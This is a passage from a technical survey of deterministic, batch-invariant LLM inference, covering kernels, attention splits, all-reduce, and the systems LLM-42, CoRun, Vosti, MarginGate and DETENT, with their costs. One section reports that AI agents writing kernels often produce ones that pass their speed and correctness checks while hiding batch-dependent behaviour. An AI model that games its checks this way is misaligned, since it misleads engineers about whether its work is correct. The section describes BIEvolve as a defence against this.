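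The loss of speed is harder to avoid for small batches. Zhao and colleagues found that the slowdown grew with the length of the sums, reaching 36.2 times, and shrank as the number of outputs rose. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, batch invariance raised the time for one decode step with 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Matrix multiplications accounted for the largest part of this increase, with each of their four groups taking between 8.61 and 19.16 milliseconds longer.

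On some GPUs, an engine can keep the fast library and just turn split-K off. A comment in one version of vLLM's code explains that split-K is the only thing that makes results depend on the batch on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. On those GPUs, this version keeps cuBLAS but gives it almost no working memory, so it has nowhere to put partial sums. On the older A100 and the newer B200, it uses the fixed-tile kernel. (Versions differ: according to Qin and colleagues, vLLM 0.28.0 used kernels written in Triton for matrix multiplication on their H200.)

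### Attention: a consistent layout and a fixed split size

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums run over the earlier tokens, and the engine may process those tokens all at once, in chunks or one at a time. The result for the token at position 1,000 has to be the same in every case.

Part of the solution is to store the keys and values in a consistent layout. The engine can do this by writing the new ones into the cache before it starts the attention kernel. The kernel then processes cached and new tokens as one continuous sequence.

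The other part concerns split-KV, which divides the sum among processors. Using a fixed number of pieces, such as four, stops other requests from affecting the split, but the result still depends on how many of the request's own tokens the engine processes together. If the engine decodes token 1,000 alone, the context has 1,000 tokens and each piece has 250. If the same token is part of a prompt chunk that ends at position 1,024, each piece has 256. Token 1,000 can't use the 24 tokens after it, so the kernel gives them zero weight, but the breaks in the sum still move from positions 250, 500 and 750 to 256, 512 and 768.

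The batch-invariant rule fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary:

| Rule | Pieces for 1,000 tokens | Pieces for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four pieces | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 256 |
| Pieces of 256 tokens | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 256, 256, 256 |

With pieces of 256 tokens, the breaks stay in the same places. The last piece contains the same 232 visible tokens in both cases, plus 24 masked ones in the longer context.

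A fixed piece size leaves processors idle when contexts are short and requests are few. Llama-3.1-8B has eight separate sets of keys and values in each layer, so if each set is cut into four pieces, one request with 1,000 tokens of context gives 32 pieces of work. A kernel that can vary the size could cut each set into 16 pieces of 62 or 63 tokens and use 128 processors. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a fixed size with some attention kernels, but with FlashAttention-3 it doesn't split the sum at all, as LMSYS explained in September 2025. That leaves as few as eight pieces of work in this example. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, batch-invariant attention added 13.97 milliseconds to the decode pass.

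### Chunk boundaries

A fixed split size is not enough if the scheduler cuts a long prompt in the middle of a piece. LMSYS gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each, chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and a split size of 2,048, which divides each prompt into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens.

SGLang's standard scheduler fills the first chunk completely, with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second unit. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut would fall somewhere else.

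In deterministic mode, the scheduler moves the cut back to the nearest multiple of 2,048. The first chunk then contains 6,000 + 2,048 = 8,048 tokens, and the second prompt's next unit waits for the following chunk. Other requests can still affect how many units fit into a chunk, but they can't split a unit. In this example, 144 of the chunk's 8,192 places stay empty. At worst, 2,047 would stay empty, almost a quarter of the chunk.

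### Sums across GPUs: a fixed tree

When GPUs share a model, a ring all-reduce starts the sum at a different GPU for each part of the message. Suppose four GPUs hold the partial results 256, 1, 1 and 0 for one value and round to BF16 after every addition. If the ring starts at the first GPU, the total is 256, because both ones are lost to rounding. If it starts at the second, the ones add up to 2 first and the total is 258. A different batch can move the value to another part of the message and so change its total.

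A fixed tree always adds the same pairs. For these four GPUs it could compute (256 + 1) + (1 + 0), which gives 256 wherever the value is. Two GPUs don't need a fixed tree, because a + b and b + a round to the same result. LMSYS reported in September 2025 that SGLang's mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs but needed changes to its reduction kernels to work on more than two.

In batch-invariant mode, vLLM restricts NVIDIA's communication library to the tree method, one protocol and one channel between GPUs. Normally the library can use several channels for a large message and a different method for a small one. vLLM also turns off its own faster all-reduce. The fixed tree makes results repeatable for a given number of GPUs, but getting the same bits from two GPUs as from four takes further changes.

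### DeepSeek's matching kernels

Batch invariance requires a fixed order of additions, but it doesn't require a single kernel. Two kernels can divide the work differently and still give the same bits if they add in the same order. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this idea in 2026 in the batch-invariant kernels it wrote to train and run its V4 models.

For decoding, DeepSeek's main attention kernel gives each sequence to one processor. This works well as long as every processor has a sequence. But if a GPU with 132 processors has 140 sequences of equal length, it handles 132 in a first wave and the other eight in a second, leaving 124 processors idle. DeepSeek therefore wrote another kernel for the incomplete last wave. It splits each sequence across several processors, which exchange data directly through memory on the chip. DeepSeek designed this kernel to add in the same order as the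 main one, so the engine can switch between them without changing any bit of the result.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own open-source library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most places. It says that further optimization made the new kernels at least as fast as standard split-K in most of the important cases. DeepSeek kept split-K for one operation because it has only 24 outputs, which leaves almost no other way to divide the work. For that operation, the kernel stores each partial sum separately and a later kernel adds them in a fixed order.

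DeepSeek calls the overall overhead minimal and the attention overhead negligible, but its description of the kernels includes no timings. The claim is plausible, since most of the slowdown in *LLM-42*'s peak-speed test seems to come from missing optimizations. But few operators have a team that can write and match kernels for each new model and GPU.

### Kernels written by AI agents

Engineers increasingly use AI agents to write and speed up GPU kernels. An agent usually has to show that its kernel is fast and that the results are close enough to a reference, but a kernel can pass both tests and still give different bits for the same input in different batches. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, October 2026) examined 131 published AI-written kernels. Batch invariance was relevant to 83 of them, and 19 of those (23%) lacked it.

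One attention kernel with this fault calculates its number of splits from the batch size when contexts average at least 32 pages of cache. It divides 528 by eight times the batch size, rounds up, and caps the result at 64. A request gets 64 splits when it is alone, nine in a batch of eight, and two in a batch of 64. This formula makes good use of the GPU, so an agent rewarded for speed would find it.

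Bao and colleagues' system, BIEvolve, adds two checks to an existing agent. Before running a kernel, it searches the code for any path by which the batch size could affect a protected setting, such as the number of splits. If the kernel passes this check and the agent's usual correctness test, BIEvolve runs one input alone and then in larger batches, and compares the results bit by bit. Only a kernel that passes goes on to the speed test. If the kernel fails, the agent gets an explanation and can try again.

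The researchers tested BIEvolve on an H100 with three agent programs, all using the model Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows the share of correct final kernels with no confirmed violation and how much of the original speed-up remained.

| Agent program | Batch-invariant without BIEvolve | Batch-invariant with BIEvolve | Speed-up kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 75.7% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Iterative Agent | 48.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
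| Evolve Agent | 78.4% | 89.2% | 102.0% |
| All three | 67.6% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The new kernels lost more of the speed-up on tasks where the agent's original kernel had broken batch invariance. They kept 86.0% of it there, compared with 95.7% on the other tasks, so some of the original speed came from adapting to the batch. These speed-ups are relative to each task's reference code, so they don't measure how the kernels compare with the best hand-written ones. Bao and colleagues also did not test any kernels in a working engine.

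In a separate test on 200 kernels, half of them with known violations, reading the code caught 83% of the violations and running the kernels caught 55%. Together they caught 92%. Running a kernel at a few batch sizes can easily miss the one size at which it changes its method, and so can testing a whole engine.

### Do deterministic modes deliver?

When LMSYS introduced SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025, it ran 50 trials of each test on Qwen3-8B, varying the batch size and mixing short and long prompts. One prompt produced 18 different answers in standard mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode with each of the three attention kernels that LMSYS tried.

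Such results apply to the models and hardware that the developers tested. *Batch-Invariant Kernels* lists DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3, GPT-OSS, Mistral and Phi models as validated for vLLM's mode. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that compares greedy answers with and without speculative decoding. The speculative run checks four tokens per pass and the other processes one, but batch-invariant mode should make their answers equal. The test sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, though it passed on other GPUs. The developers' wish list in vLLM's *[Feature]: Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* still includes support for speculative decoding, which they say might be hard.

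Qin and colleagues ran much stricter tests in September 2026, comparing every bit of the logits and using prompts with lengths close to the points where an engine might change its method. They tested four deterministic configurations on one H200 in BF16, running vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and one written in Triton. They varied the batch, the prompt chunk size, the choice between prefill and decode, and the use of the prefix cache.

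On Llama3.1-8B, three of the configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang with Triton attention also matched whenever only the batch or the chunks changed, but it failed almost every comparison of prefill with decode and one of the 14 with the prefix cache. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, all four configurations failed in every category:

| Engine and mode | Attention kernel | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Prefix cache (of 14) |
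|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | FlashAttention-3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, standard | FlashAttention-3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

*Number of matching comparisons on Gemma3-4B*

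The deterministic modes usually helped, but not always. When the chunk size changed, vLLM's results never matched in either its batch-invariant mode or its standard mode. With FlashAttention-3, neither engine's deterministic mode improved the agreement between prefill and decode.

### Why Gemma fails

Many of Gemma's layers use local attention, in which a token can draw only on a limited window of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 applies the window only if the longest context in the batch requires it, and this choice also affects its tile size. Suppose the window is 1,024 tokens and a user's request has 500. If every request in the batch is that short, the kernel can run without the window. If another request has 5,000 tokens, the kernel uses the windowed version for the whole batch, and the short request's sums may change even if the number of splits is fixed.

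In SGLang, the cache's bookkeeping can affect the choice of kernel. The engine keeps a table of where each request's keys and values are in memory. This table is wider than usual when the engine replays a recorded sequence of kernels for decoding, so FlashAttention-3 may use a different kernel even though the keys and values are the same.

SGLang's Triton kernels have a simpler problem. The engine uses different algorithms for prefill and decode, so their results rarely match on either model.

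vLLM's Triton kernel has a subtler fault. Attention turns scores into weights with exponentials, and to keep these from getting too large, the kernel subtracts the highest score so far. This running maximum starts at minus infinity, but the kernel can reset it to zero when it processes a tile where the attention window excludes every token. If the highest real score is −3, the kernel then computes exp(s) for each later score s instead of exp(s + 3). The final division would cancel the difference in exact arithmetic, but the intermediate values round differently. How the engine groups a prompt's tokens determines whether the kernel processes such a tile.

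Qin and colleagues confirmed these explanations with controlled tests, but the explanations account for only some of the mismatches. The figures show that a mode can pass on one model and fail on another with a different kind of attention, so operators should test the model they plan to serve, with their own chunk sizes and cache settings. The figures don't measure how often a user would get a different answer, since most differences in the last digits of a logit don't change the chosen token.

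### Vosti: a proof in place of more tests

Qin and colleagues wrote their own engine, Vosti, to meet the definition of determinism in the first section. It still uses continuous batching, chunked prefill and a prefix cache. The batch and the cache may change where and when Vosti computes a value, but never the sequence of operations that produces it.

At startup, Vosti chooses its kernels and tile sizes based on the model's dimensions, and it uses them for every batch. If it has no approved configuration for an operation, it stops with an error instead of searching for a fast one. Its attention kernel doesn't change any running values when a tile is fully masked, which avoids the fault in vLLM's kernel.

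Vosti also strictly limits what its prefix cache can reuse. Engines commonly find reusable text by its hash, a short number computed from the tokens, but two different texts can have the same hash. Vosti uses hashes only to find candidates, then compares the actual tokens and checks that everything before them matches too. It never reuses keys and values that it is still computing.

The proof has two parts. For the engine, the researchers used Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs. The central claim is that every entry in the KV cache has exactly the bits that Vosti would get by computing the same text from an empty cache. This holds at the start, when the cache is empty. Verus checks that every step preserves this property, whether Vosti adds a request, reuses a prefix, deletes old entries or generates a token. A request's logits therefore depend only on its own tokens.

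This argument assumes that the kernels are batch-invariant, which the other part proves. Qin and colleagues wrote an analyzer that uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to compare two runs of the same kernel. For matrix multiplication, one run processes a token in any row of a batch of any size, and the other processes the same token alone. Both start from a total of zero. The length of the sum and the tile size don't depend on the batch, so both runs take the same number of steps and add the product of the same numbers at each step. If the totals match before a step, they match after it, so they match at the end. Unlike a test, this proof covers every batch size.

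For attention, one run may be longer than the other because it contains later tokens. The analyzer proves that the extra tiles are fully masked for the token in question and do not change its values.

The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and needed about 65,000 lines of proof. Verus checks them in 53 seconds on a large server. Vosti's results also matched in all 5,488 comparisons that the researchers ran on seven Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 31 billion parameters.

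The proof still relies on several things that it doesn't check:

- The Triton compiler and the GPU must carry out the operations as the analyzer describes them.
- The analyzer itself must be correct, including its translation of the kernels.
- The facts that it proves about kernels must mean the same as the assumptions in the Verus proof, since people, not a program, matched the two.
- Attention must not encounter infinite or undefined values in the cache, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs.

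Vosti is also limited to one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't yet serve most of the largest open models. It uses one tile size for everything too. Its small tiles make it faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode at decoding but slower at prefill, where vLLM's larger tiles work better. Qin and colleagues suggest extending the analyzer to prove that two different kernels give the same bits. An engine could then choose between them according to the load, as DeepSeek's does, with a proof that the choice doesn't affect the answer.

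## Keeping the fast kernels: fixed shapes, later checking and fixed kernel choice

An engineer can also get repeatable answers without replacing most of the kernels. Standard kernels usually give the same bits when their inputs have the same shape. A server can therefore keep them if it controls the shapes, checks the tokens afterwards, or fixes the choice of kernel in advance. Researchers published systems of each kind in 2026.

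The simplest way to control the shapes is to serve one request at a time instead of batching, but the server would then lose most of its throughput. *LLM-42* reports a test in which SGLang produced 845 tokens per second for ten simultaneous requests and 931 for eleven. Each request got about 85 tokens per second in both cases, so the extra request didn't slow the others down. A request running alone would be somewhat faster, but not ten times faster, because the GPU still has to load all the weights for every token.

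Even serving one request at a time may not make outputs repeatable. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B on an H100, with greedy decoding and no other requests. In one set-up, four runs produced two different texts. At the 280th decoding step, one logit had changed between runs from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest difference BF16 can represent at that size, and two tokens had swapped places in the ranking. The variation stopped when the researchers turned off the attention kernel from cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural-network library. They didn't trace the cause inside the kernel, but controlling the batch can't help if a kernel gives different results on identical input.

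### Same shape, same bits

A kernel is position-invariant if a request gets the same bits in any row of the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. For example, a request in a batch of 32 gets the same result in row 3 as in row 20, but it may get a different result in a batch of 33.

Zhao and colleagues define this property and batch invariance formally. Let F_n be a kernel that processes a batch X of n rows, x₁ to x_n:

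- F is batch-invariant if x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j, for all batch sizes n and m and all rows i and j.
- F is position-invariant if F_n(PX) = P F_n(X) for every reordering P of the rows.

The formula for position invariance means that shuffling the requests only shuffles the results, but one request's data can still affect another's result. For example, an FP8 kernel that scales the whole batch by its largest value satisfies the formula, because that value is the same in any order. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume separately that the requests' data don't mix.

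The table combines their findings with those of *LLM-42*:

| Kernel | Same bits in any row | Same bits at any batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix multiplication | yes | no |
| Standard RMSNorm | yes | no |
| Attention with split-KV | no | no |
| Attention without split-KV | yes | yes |
| Ring all-reduce | no | no |
| Fixed-tree all-reduce | yes | yes |

Only split-KV attention and the ring all-reduce fail both tests, and an operator can avoid these two operations through settings. Matrix multiplication, which causes most of the slowdown in batch-invariant modes, can still run on the fast library if the batch size is fixed.

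The order of additions can also differ from token to token, as long as it is the same each time the server computes a given position in a given answer. A server can therefore use one method for the prompt and another for decoding, and still repeat the whole answer.

### LLM-42: decode first, check later

LLM-42, a system from January 2026, decodes in ordinary batches and checks the tokens afterwards. The idea comes from speculative decoding, but LLM-42 uses the same model for drafting and checking, so any difference between the draft and the check comes from rounding.

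Suppose the server checks four tokens at a time:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing it with other users' prompts, which makes the first token of the answer repeatable. Say this token is "The".
2. It decodes three more tokens in ordinary batches with whatever other requests are running, and gets "sky", "is" and "clear". It doesn't send these to the user yet.
3. It runs "The sky is clear" through the model in a single forward pass, called verification. This pass always has the same shape and doesn't use split-KV, so its results are repeatable. It produces a next token for each of the four positions.
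4. It compares these tokens with the ones it decoded.

If verification gives "sky", "is", "clear" and "today", the three decoded tokens match, so the server keeps them. It also keeps "today", which follows from text it has now confirmed.

If verification gives "sky" and then "looks", only "sky" matches. The server keeps "sky", takes "looks" from the verification pass, and throws away "is" and "clear". It also ignores the last two tokens from verification, because they were predicted from text containing "is". Decoding resumes after "The sky looks".

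Ordinary decoding also fills the KV cache with values whose rounding depends on the batch, and these could change a later token even if all the current ones match. LLM-42 therefore overwrites them with the keys and values from the verification pass, so the next round starts from exactly the same state in every run.

Every verification pass adds at least one token to the answer, even if every decoded token fails the check, because the first token from each pass depends only on text that the server has already confirmed. If an answer ends partway through a window (the group of tokens that the server checks together), the server fills the rest with dummy tokens to keep the shape constant.

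### How many tokens to check at once

Verification takes longer per token when windows are short, because each pass loads all the weights for only a few tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, *LLM-42* reports verification times of up to 0.75 milliseconds per token for the smallest windows and 0.05 milliseconds per token for a window of 512 tokens.

Longer windows waste more decoding, because a mismatch discards every later token in the window. In a test with 4,096 chat requests arriving at 12 per second, the recomputed tokens amounted to 6.81% with a window of 32 and 46.41% with a window of 256. If a mismatch is equally likely anywhere in a window, it discards half a window on average, so the waste should grow roughly in proportion to the window's length. In this test, making the window eight times as long increased the waste almost sevenfold.

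The waste is also uneven across requests. More than half of the requests never had a mismatch, but with a window of 256, about 40% had mismatches in at least half their checks, compared with about 5% for a window of 32.

LLM-42 gets around the trade-off by checking short windows from several requests in one pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests. A mismatch then discards at most one short window, but the GPU still processes 256 tokens together. In a test where every request had to be deterministic, the researchers measured the time within which 99% of requests finished:

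| Requests checked together | Window per request | Time for 99% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 tokens | 615 seconds |
| 1 | 128 tokens | 56 seconds |
| 1 | 512 tokens | 100 seconds |
| 4, 8 or 16 | 64, 32 or 16 tokens | 34 to 35 seconds |

How often decoding and verification disagree also depends on the traffic. When all requests were available from the start, batch sizes were steadier, and the server recomputed at most 2.4% of tokens on seven of eight workloads and 11% on the eighth.

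The share of decoded tokens that LLM-42 throws away also depends on the model. With a 64-token window, Zhao and colleagues measured 17.9% for Qwen3-8B, 24.3% for Qwen3-32B and 45.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that rounding differences in the router cause the higher share. If so, LLM-42 is least efficient on the kind of model that most large providers now use.

### MarginGate: checking only the close calls

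LLM-42 checks every token of a deterministic request, although batching flips about 1% of tokens or fewer. MarginGate, which Chu and colleagues built in May 2026, checks a token only if the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. If the check gives a different token, MarginGate uses that token and replaces its keys and values in the cache. It doesn't change earlier cache entries, because Chu and colleagues had found that errors in those entries don't grow before the first flip.

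In principle, the right threshold follows from the size of the noise. If batching never moves a logit by more than ε, the top two tokens can swap only if their gap is less than 2ε. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shift on the calibration prompts was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of about 1.8. But with a threshold of 2, 1.7% of answers to math problems still differed from the reference. Chu and colleagues had to try larger thresholds until every answer matched:

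| Model | Threshold | Tokens checked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% |

Most of these checks find no flip. Batching flips 0.48% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens on these problems, so MarginGate does about 39 checks per flip. For the DeepSeek model, checking half the tokens took longer than LLM-42's method of checking all of them in windows. Part of the time goes to restarting generation after a flip, which the prototype has to do because the engine doesn't support replacing a single cache entry.

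MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's. A threshold that worked on every test prompt can still miss a flip on a new one, and a single missed flip can change the rest of the answer. The unchecked tokens also leave batch-dependent values in the cache, so the logits may differ between runs even when the text is the same. MarginGate therefore does not meet the definition by Qin and colleagues, which requires identical logits. Chu and colleagues tested only greedy decoding, on models without mixture-of-experts layers.

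### CoRun: one shape for every step

CoRun (Zhao et al., August 2026) makes the shapes repeatable from the start, so it doesn't need to check or roll back anything. It handles prompts differently from decoding.

CoRun processes each prompt alone, at its natural length, because some prompts are hundreds of times longer than others and padding them all to the same length would waste a lot of computation. It cuts long prompts into fixed-size chunks and finishes one prompt before starting the next, so other users' prompts can't move the chunk boundaries. Since the shapes depend only on the prompt, split-KV can stay on during this stage.

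In decoding, each request contributes one token per step, so padding is simpler. CoRun fills every batch up to the largest number of requests that the server accepts, which was 256 in the tests. If 40 requests are active, the other 216 rows contain dummy tokens. CoRun turns off split-KV during decoding because the splits could depend on the other requests. It also uses a fixed-tree all-reduce.

CoRun starts a request only if the KV cache has room for the longest answer the request is allowed. The server therefore never has to discard a half-finished request's cache and recompute it, which would change the shapes.

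Zhao and colleagues argue by induction that this is enough. Take two runs with the same prompt and seed but different neighbors:

- **Start.** Each run processes the prompt alone. The kernels get the same values in the same shapes, so both runs have the same KV cache and logits. The random number generators also start in the same state, because the seed is the same.
- **Step.** Suppose the two runs have the same text, cache and generator state before some step. Both decode in a batch of 256 rows. The request may be in a different row with different neighbors, but the kernels are position-invariant, so its logits are the same. Both runs then use the same random number and pick the same token, so they also match before the next step.

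The two runs therefore match at every step. This argument depends on the kernels being position-invariant, which the researchers established by examining and testing them, not by a machine-checked proof like Vosti's.

### What CoRun's fixed shapes cost

Padding adds little computation when most of the rows are in use. Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case, with only one active request, speed fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. Beyond 64 rows, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The operator has to choose the number of rows before the server starts. A high number wastes computation in quiet periods, while a low one makes requests wait in busy periods even if the GPU could handle more.

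Processing prompts one at a time usually slows inference more than padding or turning off split-KV does. When 256 requests arrived at once for Qwen3-235B-A22B, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts and decoded nothing. Short prompts also wait behind long ones. The slowdown is smaller when all the prompts are long, because each one can keep the GPU busy by itself.

Turning off split-KV in decoding reduced throughput by 15% to 41% when prompt lengths varied widely, but by only 1% to 9% when they were similar. With very uneven lengths, a few long contexts can occupy some processors while the others sit idle.

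Qi and colleagues designed BlockLock in November 2026 to avoid some of this waste. One version, BlockLock-Rows, pads the prompts in a group to a common width, always a multiple of 64 tokens, and processes them together. For example, a group of four prompts of up to 192 tokens always has the shape 4 × 192, whatever the other three prompts contain. The requests then decode as a batch of four.

Another version, BlockLock-Pack, protects one request. It joins the prompts end to end in a block of fixed length and puts the protected prompt last. For example, in a block of 384 positions, a protected prompt of 192 tokens and another prompt of 180 leave 12 positions, which the system fills with dummy tokens. If the other prompt is shorter, the system adds more dummy tokens so that the protected prompt stays in the same positions. Only the protected request goes on to decode.

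With four requests to Qwen3-8B on an A6000 GPU, BlockLock-Rows took 1.3 seconds and the researchers' imitation of CoRun took 4.3 seconds. Prompt processing accounted for only 0.015 seconds of the difference. Nearly all the rest arose because the imitation padded the four requests to 256 rows, so setting CoRun to pad to fewer rows would have closed much of the gap.

BlockLock's guarantee holds only if the group size stays the same. The same prompt may get a different answer in a group of four than in a group of eight. The timings also come from fixed groups, so they don't show how well the method works on a server where requests constantly join and leave.

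### DETENT: fixing the choice of kernel

DETENT, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, lets the batch size vary freely and fixes the engine's choice of kernels instead. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. With these kernels, the batch can affect the output only by changing which kernel and settings the engine picks. If that choice doesn't depend on the batch, the output doesn't either, provided that the requests' data don't mix.

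The engines' own deterministic modes also fix these choices, but they use one cautious setting for each operation. DETENT looks for faster ones. Measuring every possibility would take too long, since FlashAttention-3 alone has 18,472 configurations for the models in question, and measuring each once would occupy four GPUs for 4.8 days. DETENT narrows the search by analyzing the selection rules:

1. An engineer writes the rules as a program in SelIR, a restricted form of Python, and marks every input that depends on the batch. The engine then runs this program to choose its kernels.
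2. A solver turns the program into a graph that shows which values depend on which others. For attention on Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values and 26 final choices, of which three depend on the batch.
3. The solver finds a minimum cut, the smallest set of values that blocks every path from the batch to a final choice. DETENT replaces these values, called pins, with constants.
4. The solver works out which constants are allowed, by testing them against the conditions in the program.
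5. A tuner measures some of the allowed combinations on sample traffic and picks a fast one.

The minimum cut helps most when one value controls many choices. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 choices in the expert layers depend on the batch, and fixing which row the engine uses in its table of settings for those layers fixes 14 of them.

Llama-3.1-70B needs six pins, three for attention and three for the all-reduce. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs nine, because its expert layers add three more. Without the cut, the expert layers alone would need ten. Each extra pin multiplies the number of combinations the tuner has to search.

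DETENT still needs suitable kernels. Xin and colleagues modified FlashAttention-3 so that split-KV uses fixed-size pieces, wrote their own all-reduce kernels, and used DeepSeek's DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication. With these, DETENT passed all their batch-invariance tests with both models and both engines. DETENT and Vosti both fix their kernels in advance, but DETENT, unlike Vosti, has no proof that its kernels are batch-invariant and leaves that to the user.

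### Tuning, and what happens when traffic changes

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the pins and a few other settings have 1,607,040 allowed combinations. Kernels for different operations normally run one after another, so their times add up and the tuner can find the best settings for each operation, such as attention or all-reduce, separately. This leaves 3,020 candidates, of which the tuner measured 76 in one case. The operations influence each other slightly, but Xin and colleagues calculate that the combination the tuner picks is at most 2.1% slower than the best one.

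With a limit of five minutes per type of operation, tuning for one kind of traffic took 605 to 1,148 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 690 to 1,006 seconds for Llama-3.1-70B. The settings then stay fixed while the server runs.

This makes speed depend on how well the sample traffic resembles the real traffic. Changes in load have little effect. Using one set of settings for all loads of the same kind of traffic raised latency by 2.7% for the Qwen model and 1.1% for the Llama model, compared with settings tuned for each load. A change in the kind of traffic can have a larger effect. When Xin and colleagues tuned the Qwen model for short chat messages and then sent it long scientific papers, each token took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right settings. In that case, the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. The Llama model never slowed by more than a factor of 1.22.

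Retuning restores the speed but can change the answers, because the settings are the T in the formula from the first section. In one test, the settings for eight simultaneous requests used split-KV and those for heavier loads didn't, so the same prompt could produce different text. An operator who wants to reproduce an old answer needs a record of the settings that produced it.

### Determinism for selected requests only

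Often only some of a server's traffic needs repeatable answers, such as safety audits and software tests. Batch-invariant kernels can't be used for only some of the requests in a batch, because all the tokens in a batch go through the same kernels. *LLM-42* reports that in the test with eleven requests, turning on SGLang's deterministic mode for just one request cut the total from 931 tokens per second to 415. An operator could run separate batches for the two kinds of request, but each batch would then be smaller and less efficient.

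In LLM-42, the user flags a request as deterministic, and the server checks only flagged requests. With one flagged request out of eleven, the server produced 911 tokens per second. Unflagged requests still lose a little time because the prototype pauses every request during a check. MarginGate can also protect individual requests.

The advantage shrinks as more users ask for determinism. With 256 active requests and a window of 64 tokens, an average of four requests finish a window at every step, so the server is checking almost constantly. The advantage is also smaller if DETENT can make every request deterministic for a few percent more latency, as Xin and colleagues report, because operators then have less reason to choose which requests to make deterministic.

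### Delay, cached text and engineering work

| | LLM-42 | CoRun | DETENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic requests | those with the flag | all | all |
| When tokens reach the user | after each check | at once, but the first token waits for earlier prompts | at once |
| Reuse of cached prefixes | no | not covered by the guarantee | yes |
| Few active requests | ordinary batches, plus checks | mostly padding | fast if tuned for it |
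| Main engineering work | checks and rollback | changes to the scheduler | selection programs, kernels and tuning |

LLM-42's delay matters most to a person who reads the answer as it appears. At 50 tokens per second, a 64-token window takes 1.3 seconds to fill, so the text arrives in bursts. The bursts don't affect a program that waits for the complete answer.

The lack of prefix reuse affects agents more. LLM-42 can't share cached text between turns because it adds numbers in a different order in prefill and in decoding, so the result would depend on whether the cache still held the earlier answer. CoRun's induction argument only holds if a prompt goes through the model in the same shapes every time, and a cached prefix would change those shapes. DETENT's attention kernel splits the sum at the same places however much of the prompt is cached, so it can reuse the text safely.

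CoRun takes the least work to set up. Zhao and colleagues mostly added a wrapper around vLLM's scheduler that hides the other requests while one prompt is running, and used the engine's existing settings to pad the decode batches. LLM-42 needs more changes to the engine but ran on several other models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, without any new code. DETENT takes the most work, because someone has to write a selection program for each type of kernel. After writing theirs, Xin and colleagues could move DETENT to eight more combinations of model, engine and hardware by changing only the deployment descriptions. They plan to have language models help write future selection programs.

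## What deterministic serving costs in speed, money and capability

Measured slowdowns from deterministic serving range from a few percent to more than tenfold. The largest occurred on overloaded servers, where requests spend much of their time waiting. In throughput tests of SGLang from November 2026, determinism raised the GPU time per token by between 4% and 55%, depending on the model and the method. Tests so far have shown no loss of accuracy, but operators lose some features and take on extra maintenance.

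### Measurements of whole servers

The table shows the time each deterministic system took divided by the time the same engine took in standard mode, so 1.00 would mean no slowdown. For Vosti, the baseline is vLLM's batch-invariant mode instead. Throughput results are converted to the equivalent time.

| Date | Source | Set-up | Measure | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, one job | total time | 2.12 at first (55 s against 26 s), then 1.62 (42 s) |
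| Sept. 2025 | LMSYS | SGLang 0.5.3, Qwen3-8B, one H200, 256 requests | total time | 1.24 to 1.46, average 1.34 |
| Jan. 2026 | *LLM-42* | SGLang 0.5.3rc0, Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe, 4,096 requests available at the start | throughput | 1.32 to 1.56 (24% to 36% fewer tokens per second) |
| Jan. 2026 | *LLM-42* | same, 12 and 18 requests per second | median latency | 2.16 and 3.73 |
| Jan. 2026 | *LLM-42* | same, 11 requests, one of them deterministic | decoding throughput | SGLang's mode 2.24 (415 tokens per second against 931), LLM-42 1.02 (911) |
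| Aug. 2026 | Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0, Qwen3-235B-A22B, 32 requests | one decode step | vLLM's mode 4.56 (88.4 ms against 19.4), CoRun 1.68 (32.6 ms) |
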